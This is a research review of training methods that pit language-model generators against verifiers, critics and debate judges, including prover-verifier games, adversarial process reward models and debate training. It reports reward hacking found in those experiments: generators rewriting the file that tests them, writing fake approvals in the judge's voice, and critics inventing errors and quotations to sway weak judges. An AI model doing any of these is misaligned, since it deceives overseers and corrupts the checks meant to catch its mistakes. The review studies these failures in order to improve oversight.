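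Kirchner and colleagues also gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover trained only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually unintelligible, and the contractors grew slower and less accurate. When training included the verifier, the contractors' accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose over the rounds and ended about level with their accuracy on the initial model's. Their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell, which suggests that errors that fool a small model also tend to fool people in a hurry. The sneaky prover result comes from a pilot study with design flaws, and all the solutions were to problems from one fairly easy dataset.

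The helpful prover solved more problems than the initial model but fewer than a model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee report 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model. Researchers call this shortfall the legibility tax.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee avoid the legibility tax by dividing the prover's work. They train a solver only for correctness, then freeze its weights. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's solution for the verifier without changing the answer. A sneaky translator must defend a wrong answer, and it is given the correct one so that it can avoid it.

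Let v′ be the verifier's score for a translation, standardised within a group of four attempts. Either translator loses 2 if it breaks its role or scores no higher than the group's average. Otherwise, the sneaky translator earns v′, and the faithful translator earns v′ if the solver was right and −v′ if the solver was wrong. The minus sign only partly discourages a highly persuasive defence of a wrong answer. Because a translation that scores at or below average still loses 2, the faithful translator does best in that case by being slightly more convincing than average.

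The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems, the translated solutions on 56.9%, and Kim and Lee's own version of the older method on only 22.3%. The first two scores should be close by design, since the translator learned to copy the solver's answer and did so 99.8% of the time. The comparison with the older method is less clear because its prover had no room to reason before it wrote its proof, which Kim and Lee name as another possible cause of its low score.

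The verifier is again rewarded for accuracy, and only the sneaky translator is trained against it. That translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong proofs in the second round than in the first, so the verifier became harder to fool. The translations also became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check.

### A generator that only sabotages

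A verifier can also be trained against a sneaky prover alone. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a process reward model, which is a verifier that judges single steps of a solution. Their generator takes a correct step from a worked solution and tries to turn it into a wrong one that the verifier will accept. The generator is used only during training. Afterwards, the verifier guides a separate solver, which therefore can't learn to write misleading answers from the adversarial training.

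| Rewritten step | Verdict | Generator's reward | Verifier's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Still correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The game isn't zero-sum because the total of the two rewards varies. The verifier's reward is for accuracy, and it conflicts with the generator's only over whether the verifier catches a wrong step. If the generator always sabotages, a verifier could still score well by rejecting every step. To prevent this, half of the verifier's training steps are original correct ones, and the rest come from current and past versions of the generator.

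The anchor is a program that compares each rewritten step with the original. Among other things, it checks whether the two are algebraically equivalent, agree numerically and have consistent units. This saves the cost of human labels, but the verifier can learn only what those rules capture about correctness.

Juneja and colleagues use two devices to stabilise training. They add an entropy bonus, which rewards each model for keeping its choices varied, to the usual KL penalty. They also replace the ordinary gradient step with an "optimistic" one. If z holds both models' weights, η is the step size and F gives the gradients of their losses, the update is

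z(t+1) = z(t) − η[2F(z(t)) − F(z(t−1))]

Correcting with the previous gradient damps the circling seen in the xy game. With the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS as solver, accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 91.0% with both the entropy bonus and the optimistic step, 86.4% without the entropy bonus, and 84.6% without the optimistic step. The same solver reached 87.6% with a search method that needs no trained verifier, so removing either the bonus or the step eliminated the adversarial verifier's advantage on this benchmark.

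Juneja and colleagues also offer a proof that the regularised game converges, but it has a gap. They assume that penalising each model separately is enough to pull both towards one equilibrium. This works when the rewards have a constant sum, because the effects of each model's choices on the other then cancel out. Here the sum ranges from −2 to 1, so the penalties have to outweigh the effects that remain, and the penalty weights are only 0.01. The researchers do not claim to find the equilibrium in practice.

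They report that their verifier raised solvers' accuracy by 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier process reward model, averaged over five benchmarks and four solvers. Averaging their individual scores gives a gain of about 2.3 points. The largest discrepancy is for the earlier method with one solver, where they print an average of 72.6% but the five scores average 79.9%. The gains came from the unfamiliar benchmarks, as the new verifier was no better on MATH problems like those it had trained on.

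Two observations suggest that the generator's errors help train the verifier. A larger generator improved the results more than a larger verifier did. The verifier also tended to miss solutions that applied a theorem outside its conditions, and the researchers suspect that their generator had difficulty producing such errors. *Self-Play Critic* (2025) also trains a critic against a sneaky generator, but the winner of each exchange earns a positive reward and the loser a negative one, which makes it closer to a zero-sum game.

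### One accusation at a time

*RLAC* comes closest to a pure zero-sum bounty. It starts from the idea that an answer is only as good as its worst fault. If R is 1 when an answer meets a criterion c and 0 when it doesn't, the answer is fully correct only if

the minimum of R over all criteria = 1

A program may have an unlimited number of possible test inputs, so nobody can check every criterion. The critic names one criterion it thinks the answer fails, the outside validator tests only that criterion, and the winner receives a reward of 1.

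The critic can't succeed by calling everything faulty, because a false claim earns no reward. It also can't stop checking, as verifiers can in an inspection game, because it must always claim some fault. But when an answer has no faults, every claim earns 0 and the critic learns nothing from it. The training signal therefore still fades as the generator improves.

For biographies, the validator first confirms that the disputed claim appears in the sentence the critic pointed to, so the critic can't invent a claim to refute. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia. For code, the validator runs the critic's test input on both the generator's program and a reference program, and compares the outputs. Another language model wrote the reference programs, which have passed the dataset's own tests, but those tests contain some errors.

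Having the verifier flag specific claims as errors greatly reduces the checking needed. On eight-sentence biographies with an 8-billion-parameter model, *RLAC* reached a FactScore (the share of claims that Wikipedia supports) of 0.889 with about 77,000 validator calls. A method that checked every claim reached 0.867 with about 439,000 calls.

The comparison between a trained and a frozen critic is more ambiguous. These are the averages per eight-sentence biography with a 4-billion-parameter model:

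| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

The generator paired with the frozen critic had a slightly higher FactScore, but partly because it made fewer claims, and the researchers regard its score as inflated. With the trained critic, biographies contained about five more facts, of which about four were correct, so the trained critic is better if coverage matters. However, the reward doesn't count coverage, and each extra claim gives the critic another chance to find an error.

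The trained critic remained better than the frozen critic at finding errors. By round 16, about 40% of its error reports were correct, compared with about 19% for the frozen one. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the generator solved 93.3% after training with the trained critic and 92.1% after training with the frozen one, a difference of two problems.

Most of the improvement in factual precision came from the validator, since it appeared even when the critic was not trained. Opposed rewards with a random validator produced no improvement. Training the critic kept pressure on the generator, but no run trained the critic on a different reward, such as one for accuracy, for comparison with the zero-sum reward.

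### Discriminators that learn from reference answers

Other systems keep the GAN's discriminator and combine it with different anchors. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, add one to training with an answer key. They cut each chain of reasoning into slices of up to about 320 tokens, and the discriminator judges whether each slice is sound. The rewards are:

Generator: 1 if the final answer is right + the share of slices judged sound

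Discriminator: the GAN objective + 0.5 × the agreement between its slice verdicts and the correctness of the final answer

The discriminator's two terms conflict whenever the generator reasons well, because the agreement term favours approving the generator's slices while the GAN term favours marking them as generated. The GAN term may still help limit excessive approval. Liu and colleagues warn that a discriminator could drift towards overly positive judgments, and the agreement term encourages this as the generator improves. If 90% of final answers are right, approving every slice gives 90% agreement. Approving everything scores badly on the GAN term, because half of the slices in that term come from the generator.

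The table shows accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions for a generator that scored 54.0% and 38.0% before training.

| Verifier used alongside the answer key | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| Fixed, without special preparation | 56.7% | 40.4% |
| Fixed, fine-tuned to judge slices | 58.6% | 42.0% |
| Trained on agreement alone | 59.4% | 42.8% |
| Trained on the GAN objective alone | 60.2% | 43.3% |
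| Trained on both | 61.3% | 44.3% |

On AIME 2024, the fixed fine-tuned verifier provided 2.3 of the 5.0 points gained over the answer key alone. It had learned from judgments by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, so part of the improvement came from o4-mini. Adding the opposed GAN term to the agreement term raised the score by another 1.9 points in 2024 and 1.5 in 2025. Each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The scores are averaged over three training runs and 30 attempts per problem, but gaps this small are weak evidence about which term matters more.

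Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, rely on expert answers instead of an answer key. In their first design, a critic saw one answer and guessed whether an expert or the generator had written it. Training became unstable, which they attribute to the balance problem: as the generator approached expert quality, the critic's verdicts became random. Their final method, RARO, shows the critic the expert's and the generator's answers together and lets it declare a tie.

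| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the generator's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | τ₁ | τ₂ |

The best-scoring values in the mathematics tests were τ₁ = 0.55 and τ₂ = 0.6. A tie then gives the two roles a total reward of 1.15, compared with 1 for any other verdict, so the game is no longer zero-sum and both roles can gain from ties. But a tie lowers the critic's expected reward as long as it can pick out the expert's answer more than 55% of the time. Both roles share one set of weights, but training credits each role only with its own reward. Accuracy stayed between 40.2% and 42.0% as τ₂ varied from 0.2 to 0.6, so the exact total seems to matter little.

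A replay buffer, which keeps showing the critic old answers so that it doesn't forget how to catch earlier tactics, mattered more than the tie option. Without the buffer, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 35.4% on DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems, compared with 41.3% for the full method. Simple imitation of the expert answers gave 35.7%, so the adversarial game brought no benefit without the buffer. Removing the tie option lowered accuracy to 38.6%, a drop of 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 2 points.

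Cai and colleagues also compared RARO, which relies on expert answers, with training that uses a real checker. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, RARO reached 54.4% and training with a checker reached 57.7%. The gap was wider on DeepMath with a 7-billion-parameter model, where RARO scored 57.5% and training with a checker scored 66.2%. The best method without a checker or a critic scored 49.3%. The critic was also useful after training, when using it to choose among 16 answers in a knockout tournament raised the smaller model's accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 53.6%.

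RARO is mainly useful for tasks without a checker, such as writing poetry. Its poems beat the expert's in 25.0% of comparisons judged by GPT-5, while poems from a model trained by imitation won 5.9%. The critic's reward depends on who wrote the poem, so a collection of poor expert poems would train both the critic and the generator to favor poor poems.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the effects of opposition and anchor, because it tests a discriminator and an automatic check separately and together. The discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's answers from demonstrations. In the combined method, the generator's reward is the discriminator's score, D, if its answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. On a bug-fixing task, the combination raised accuracy from 50% to 65%. The discriminator alone kept the edits small, as human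 programmers do, but didn't improve accuracy.

A second task had a deliberately flawed check. The generator had to solve a number puzzle in one file, but it could also rewrite the file that tested its answer. After learning from demonstrations, the generator trained on the check alone and cheated in more than 96% of cases. A KL penalty towards the starting model didn't prevent this. With the discriminator added, cheating fell to about 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Training on the discriminator alone led to little cheating but also little improvement in accuracy.

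The GAN formula explains why the discriminator helped. Cheating appeared in 10% of the demonstrations. If the generator cheats 96% of the time, an ideal discriminator scores a cheating answer at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.96), or about 0.09, and an honest one at about 0.96. Cheating scores low because it is far more common in the generator's answers than in the demonstrations, not because it is wrong. An ideal discriminator would stop discouraging cheating once the generator's rate also fell to 10%, although the real one pushed the rate below that.

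A reward that doesn't depend on correctness can also mislead a discriminator. When Damani and colleagues trained one on full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short in response. Training became steadier when the discriminator saw only summaries of each story's plot, style and tone.

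## Debate training before a fixed judge

Many tasks, such as open-ended research, have no answer key, test runs or collection of expert answers. Debate instead uses the verdict of a judge, either a person or a third model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training a model to debate a copy of itself. The two copies take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the copy that gave the most true and useful information.

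Most recent experiments use a version in which the generator answers a question and the critic comments on the answer. If the judge accepts the answer with probability r, the generator's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines the rewards in the same way. Because the rewards always sum to 1, the generator and critic can't both gain by approving a wrong answer. But r depends only on the verdict of a judge that weighs arguments and can be wrong, whereas in *RLAC* an outside validator settles each dispute by testing the critic's claim. The judge's weights stay fixed during training, but both models can learn to win by exploiting its errors instead of by being right, which is called judge hacking.

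*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes debate's central assumption as being that telling the truth is easier than lying. If so, training should lead both copies of the model towards honesty. The paper left open whether this holds for statements that are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. The first experiment by Irving and colleagues avoided both problems. Two debaters revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple classifier, and its accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't forge them, so the pixels were the kind of hard evidence that makes bounties safe.

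### Debaters with assigned sides

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained language models to debate multiple-choice questions about short stories. One copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model defended the right answer and another defended a tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. The reward for each speech was the judge's confidence in the speaker's side, so training did not reward the debaters for making the judge accurate. Even so, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often with the fully trained debaters than with the same models before self-play.

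The comparison was a "consultant", a model that argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. Training made the consultant more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before training, while the consultant quoted fewer and repeated itself. Debaters that did well with GPT-4-Turbo as judge also did well with GPT-4o, which they had never trained with (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned the quirks of one judge.

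Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from showing the judge a case for each side, and rebuttal added little. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time in debates, 75% when it read two consultants who never saw each other's arguments, and 68% with a single consultant. The experiment is limited in what it can show about generators because a debater assigned a wrong answer has to defend it.

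### Training against a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the generator chooses its own answer. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model's verdicts provide the reward.) One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both generator and critic, with shared weights and separate prompts. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on each debate. r is the share of votes for the generator, so six votes give the generator a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

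The problems resemble those in the AIME competition. The researchers used the answer key to measure progress but not to compute the debate rewards. Working alone, the judge solves about 66% of the problems. The generator starts slightly below that level and soon overtakes it.

Each batch trains both the generator and the critic. For each problem, the training program picks a turn at random, keeps the earlier turns fixed, samples several versions of the chosen turn and continues the debate from each version until the judge gives a verdict. About half of the training therefore goes to the generator's answers and half to the critic's objections.

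| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.726 | 3 |
| Judge, with a trained critic | 0.747 | 4 |
| Answer key | 0.773 | 1 |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, but the absolute gain was only 2 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

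The difference after the peak matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop there. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, but with the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps.

To measure the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

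TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has an MCC of 0, even if most answers are right. The 90%-accurate verifier from the first section would score about 0.77. MCC fell steadily when the generator trained against the judge alone, and stayed stable for much longer when the critic was included.

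Without a critic, the generator's tactics became blatant, and it wrote comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic declaring the solution sound. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. In one case, the generator gave a wrong answer to a counting problem, surrounded it with invented approvals and predicted an "easy win", and the judge accepted it. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the generator didn't adopt these tactics, although it still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

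Slower training could explain part of the stability. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the generator's answers, so the generator changed less per step than it did without a critic. They report no run without a critic at the lower rate. The difference in tactics is harder to explain this way, because the generator with a critic still didn't start impersonating the judge after its period of fast improvement.

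Opposed rewards can make two models cycle, so the researchers checked for this by also pairing generators and critics from slightly different points in training. Both roles improved early and had roughly leveled off by 40% of the way through training, with no clear sign of cycling.

In preliminary runs, neither a frozen critic nor a rule that allowed draws did better than the judge alone, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the generator. In another variant, which had no critic, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem, and the preferred one earned 1 and the other 0. These rewards also have a constant total, yet the generator hacked the judge faster than when the judge scored one solution at a time. Competition before a judge is evidently not enough, and the benefit of debate depends on a critic that looks for errors.

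### How the critic beats the judge

The favourable result required a limit on the length of the critic's objections. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the generator's accuracy collapsed. The main runs therefore limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 visible words and penalised any excess, but did not restrict its private reasoning. At 150 words, the critic started using bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, though accuracy held up.

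Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error it has found.

The reward makes the critic dishonest. The default prompt described the critic as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that change the answer. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved the same way as a critic told to present the strongest case against every solution. If the judge would give all eight votes to a correct answer, a critic that confirms the answer gets a reward of 0. A quibble about whether the problem meant real or complex numbers might win one vote, for a reward of 0.125. Any chance of a stray vote therefore gives quibbling a higher expected reward than agreeing, regardless of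 the prompt.

The critic also has an advantage because it sees the answer before it writes. It can adapt its objection to that answer, while the generator has to write a solution that will survive whatever objection follows. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that lies, and compare it to a lawyer who argues one side regardless of the facts. They plan to deploy only the generator's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so the critic's honesty matters to them only insofar as it affects that answer. This defence doesn't apply if a developer also wants a usable verifier after training.

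The critic's bluffing got worse with a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem by itself. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the generator of misreading the question, which easily swayed the judge. The judge stayed reliable longest when the generator could rebut the critique, less long with only a critique, and least long with no critic. Accuracy with the rebuttal nearly matched that of ordinary debate before the full-strength judge.

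The generator argued poorly in its rebuttals, using capital letters and accusations of its own. In preliminary runs with the full-strength judge, a rebuttal had brought no advantage. Adding a turn also reduces the first answer's share of training from a half to about a third, which again slows any hacking there.

Kenton and colleagues also told the generator to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode this prompt too, and the generator went back to solving the problems, with a peak accuracy similar to that of normally prompted runs. In a run with the weakened judge, they told the critic to argue for whichever verdict was wrong. The critic fabricated arithmetic errors throughout, and training did not correct it. The opposed reward thus pushed the generator back towards correct answers but did not similarly push the critic towards truthfulness.

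Another experiment tested whether the critic could recognise errors. With the generator frozen, the researchers trained the critic on true labels using two different rewards. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect learned to do so with reasonable accuracy, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the true verdict improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict. The model could therefore recognise many errors, and the bottleneck was the judge, which truthful arguments swayed less than they should have.

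### Better answers before a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues. In that experiment, the generator's accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate, which misled the judge into rejecting a growing share of correct solutions. In a version with a second round, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. The published curves come from a single random seed.

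A generator can improve even when the judge rejects most correct answers, because its average gain from being right is the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, a gain of 0.40. Harsh critiques then reduce these rates to 40% and 5%. The judge now rejects most correct answers, but being right still gains the generator 0.35. If the critic becomes so dominant that the rates fall to 2% and 1%, the gain is 0.01 and the generator has almost nothing to learn from. GANs have the same balance problem. This problem would account for both the rising accuracy under spurious critiques and the collapse that Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe when the critic has no limit.

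The two groups therefore saw similar behaviour, but Wells and colleagues emphasise the judge's decline, while Kenton and colleagues emphasise that the judge held up better than it did without a critic.

Wells and colleagues used MATH, an older benchmark whose problems their starting model, Qwen3-30B, had largely mastered both solving and judging. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. A judge that starts out nearly perfect can get much worse but only slightly better. Easy problems also give a critic fewer chances to win honestly. If 95% of answers are right, only 5 in 100 contain an error, compared with about 25 in 100 at the peak of the debate runs.

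Wells and colleagues saw the sharpest decline when the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model than the debaters. The decline was slower when the judge was the same model as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, which could solve most of its problems alone and usually checked the mathematics step by step. After they weakened it, their critic bluffed in much the same way.

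The 768-token limit allowed several times as many words as the 50 to 150 that Kenton and colleagues permitted, but it also covered the critic's reasoning. Their critic could reason privately at any length to look for an error, then had very little space to exaggerate it.

The critic spoke last in both debate formats that Wells and colleagues tested and in Google DeepMind's main runs, so speaking order doesn't explain why the two groups' main results differ. But the generator spoke last in the rebuttal that helped the weakened judge, and that order would also have prevented the late reversal.

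These explanations are plausible, but the two groups' main experiments differ in task, judge and length limit, and also in models and training methods. Kenton and colleagues varied the judge's strength, the word limit and the final turn within their set-up, and Wells and colleagues compared two judges. Those comparisons don't show how much each factor contributed to the difference between their results.

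### What an untrained critic adds

A critic may help a judge by pointing out errors, even without training on opposed rewards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this without any training. The generator wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic commented on it and was free to agree or disagree. In the comparison, the generator argued for its own solution with no critic. The table gives the change in the judge's macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores on correct and incorrect answers). It also shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself in the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed.

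| Debaters / judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings, where it classified answers better than the judge alone and the judge kept checking. The gain for the larger Qwen pair halved to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that developers could check before training whether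 the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge tests the critic's opinion.

Where the critic helped, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct answers about as often as before. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument did not measurably change the verdicts.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, went a step closer to training by selecting among outputs and leaving the models' weights unchanged. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker model judged every pair. "Best of n" means drawing n of these at random and keeping the one that scores highest for its side. The probability of selecting the solution ranked k out of N, counting from the worst, is

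(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With n = 10 and N = 50, the top-ranked solution is chosen about 18% of the time, compared with 2% if the choice were random. Raising n for the generator and the critic separately shows what each contributes.

On LiveCodeBench, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest raised the generator's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic, without selecting among its critiques, reversed this. Also selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference on any of the three tasks, within the margin of error. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs in Lean, where giving the generator more thinking time helped more than debate.

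This seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, whose frozen critics failed, but the difference in methods probably explains much of the disagreement. As Arcadia Alignment points out, best-of-n selection works on one question at a time, so it can't develop a trick that works on every question. Reinforcement learning can develop such tricks, and impersonating the judge is one of them. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their data, persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did, perhaps because a judge's weaknesses are the same from one problem to the next. A frozen critic can't adapt to a tactic that carries over like this. However, Kenton and colleagues give no figures for those runs, so the case for training the critic is weaker than their case for having one.

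Training also changes which mistakes a critic makes. When the untrained critics in Elasky and colleagues' study were wrong, they had mostly endorsed bad solutions and seldom invented faults in good ones. The trained critics did the reverse. The opposed reward removed the incentive for mutual approval but replaced it with a contest to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which the critic wins by default if its objections have no length limit. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, found something similar in prover–estimator debate, a variant in which one model estimates how likely the other's claims are to be true. Despite the game's theoretical guarantees, the trained agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no information.

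Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models are trying as hard as they can to win. The protection against mutual approval depends on this too, because models that already shared some other aim could cooperate to fool the judge and accept whatever rewards resulted. Debate training starts from models that don't yet do this, and each small step towards it lowers the reward of one of them. Training may therefore prevent such cooperation from developing without being able to undo it once it exists.

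## Language-model verifiers tied to the generator's success

Developers can also train a verifier as the generator's partner instead of its opponent. Researchers often call such pairs "co-evolving" or "mutually reinforcing", but neither term specifies the verifier's reward. Most of these verifiers are rewarded for accuracy, and fewer share a reward with the generator. The basis for their verdicts also varies, from an answer key to the model's own judgment.

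### Verifiers trained on true labels

In *RL Tango*, an answer key supports both models' rewards. For a solution with K steps, the generator earns

1 if the final answer matches the key, and 0 otherwise

+1/K for each step the verifier marks correct, and −1/K for each step it marks incorrect

The verifier earns an accuracy reward for its final verdict, plus 0.8 times a formatting score. It earns nothing for marking individual steps correctly, although those marks help train the generator. The researchers therefore gave the verifier 40 training steps before using its marks to train the generator. They also gave the marks a small weight, which under GRPO started at 10% and decayed towards 0.1%.

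After 200 generator steps, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 46.1%, compared with 37.0% for training on the answer key alone. The score on AIME 2025 rose from 10% to 20%, but that is only three more problems. The verifier also became fairly good at locating errors. It scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, a set of solutions with annotated mistakes, while a prompted model of the same size and family scored 32.6.

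In a smaller experiment, the researchers froze each model in turn. The task was to join the last letters of several words, so they could label every step automatically. With a frozen verifier, the generator made no progress for 20 steps and finished below a generator trained without any verifier. With a frozen generator, the verifier soon stopped improving. Co-training helped, but the experiment didn't compare different rewards for the verifier.

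Even with an answer key, a program has to recognise the answer. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, tested a rule-based checker called Math-Verify on 1,098 labelled responses. It was right about 96% of the responses it accepted, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones, often because it couldn't extract an answer in an unusual format. They therefore trained a verifier that reads the question, the reference answer and the response, and gives a score R. The generator's reward is σ(R), the score mapped to between 0 and 1. The verifier updates alongside the generator by minimising

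−log σ(R(correct response) − R(wrong response))

The correct response is one that the generator wrote and Math-Verify accepts. An assistant model writes the wrong response by changing the correct one to reach a different answer, which Math-Verify must reject. The verifier therefore learns from correctness, as it would under an accuracy reward, and is not rewarded for the generator's success.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

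| Source of the generator's reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen verifier | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Co-trained verifier | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The frozen verifier failed even though it could see the reference answer and had scored 89.4% on a verification test. Around step 120, its rewards rose to almost 1.0 while the generator's accuracy collapsed. With co-training, the rewards stayed near 0.5. The verifier's score on the same test hardly changed, so the updates probably closed the loopholes this generator was finding without making the verifier much better in general. Co-training did only half a point better than using Math-Verify, a simple rule-based checker, alone.

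Proofs are harder to check because they have no final answer to compare with a key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a language model that writes and checks mathematical proofs, training alternates between improving the verifier and using it to improve the generator. The verifier is trained for accuracy on labelled proofs, but it can correctly judge a proof to be wrong while citing an error that isn't there. For example, a proof might fail at line 12 while the verifier objects to line 3, which is sound. If the reward depended only on the verdict, the verifier would still receive the full reward, and a generator that followed its criticism would rewrite the wrong line.

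The developers added a check they call meta-verification, which tests whether the faults the verifier lists are real. They report that this substantially reduced invented faults. In debate, critics invent faults because they are rewarded when they fool the judge. Here the verifier was not rewarded for the generator's failure, so opposed rewards can't be the only cause of false criticism. It can also arise when the reward ignores the reasons for a verdict.

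The generator in *DeepSeekMath-V2* also receives a reward for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before submitting them. As the proofs became harder, the developers used more compute for verification to label new proofs without human graders. This lets training continue where expert labels are scarce, but it makes the labels depend more on the models being trained. The developers report strong results on competition mathematics.

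### One reward for a whole team

An accuracy reward requires the developer to define the verifier's job and label its verdicts. A shared reward requires neither, because the models can learn for themselves when checking is worth the effort. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, provide the best evidence that this can work. One 120-billion-parameter model plays a chief executive and up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. The team's reward is

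R = the sum of all rewards that all its agents earn during the task

Training gives every agent's output the same credit, based on how the shared reward R compares with its value on other attempts at the task. An agent that finds a fault in another agent's work receives no separate reward for it.

Checking became more common anyway. Over 200 training steps, the share of runs that included a peer review rose from 40% to 67%. In the software environments, the share of hires in verification roles rose by 13.5 percentage points. The average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. These teams can repair a fault before submitting their work, the condition that made checking worthwhile in the earlier example with retries.

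Other features of the training may have encouraged reviews. The time limit grew from two hours to just over five, which left more time for them, and teams lost reward for hiring fewer agents than their budget allowed. But similar changes in behaviour also appeared on tasks held out from training.

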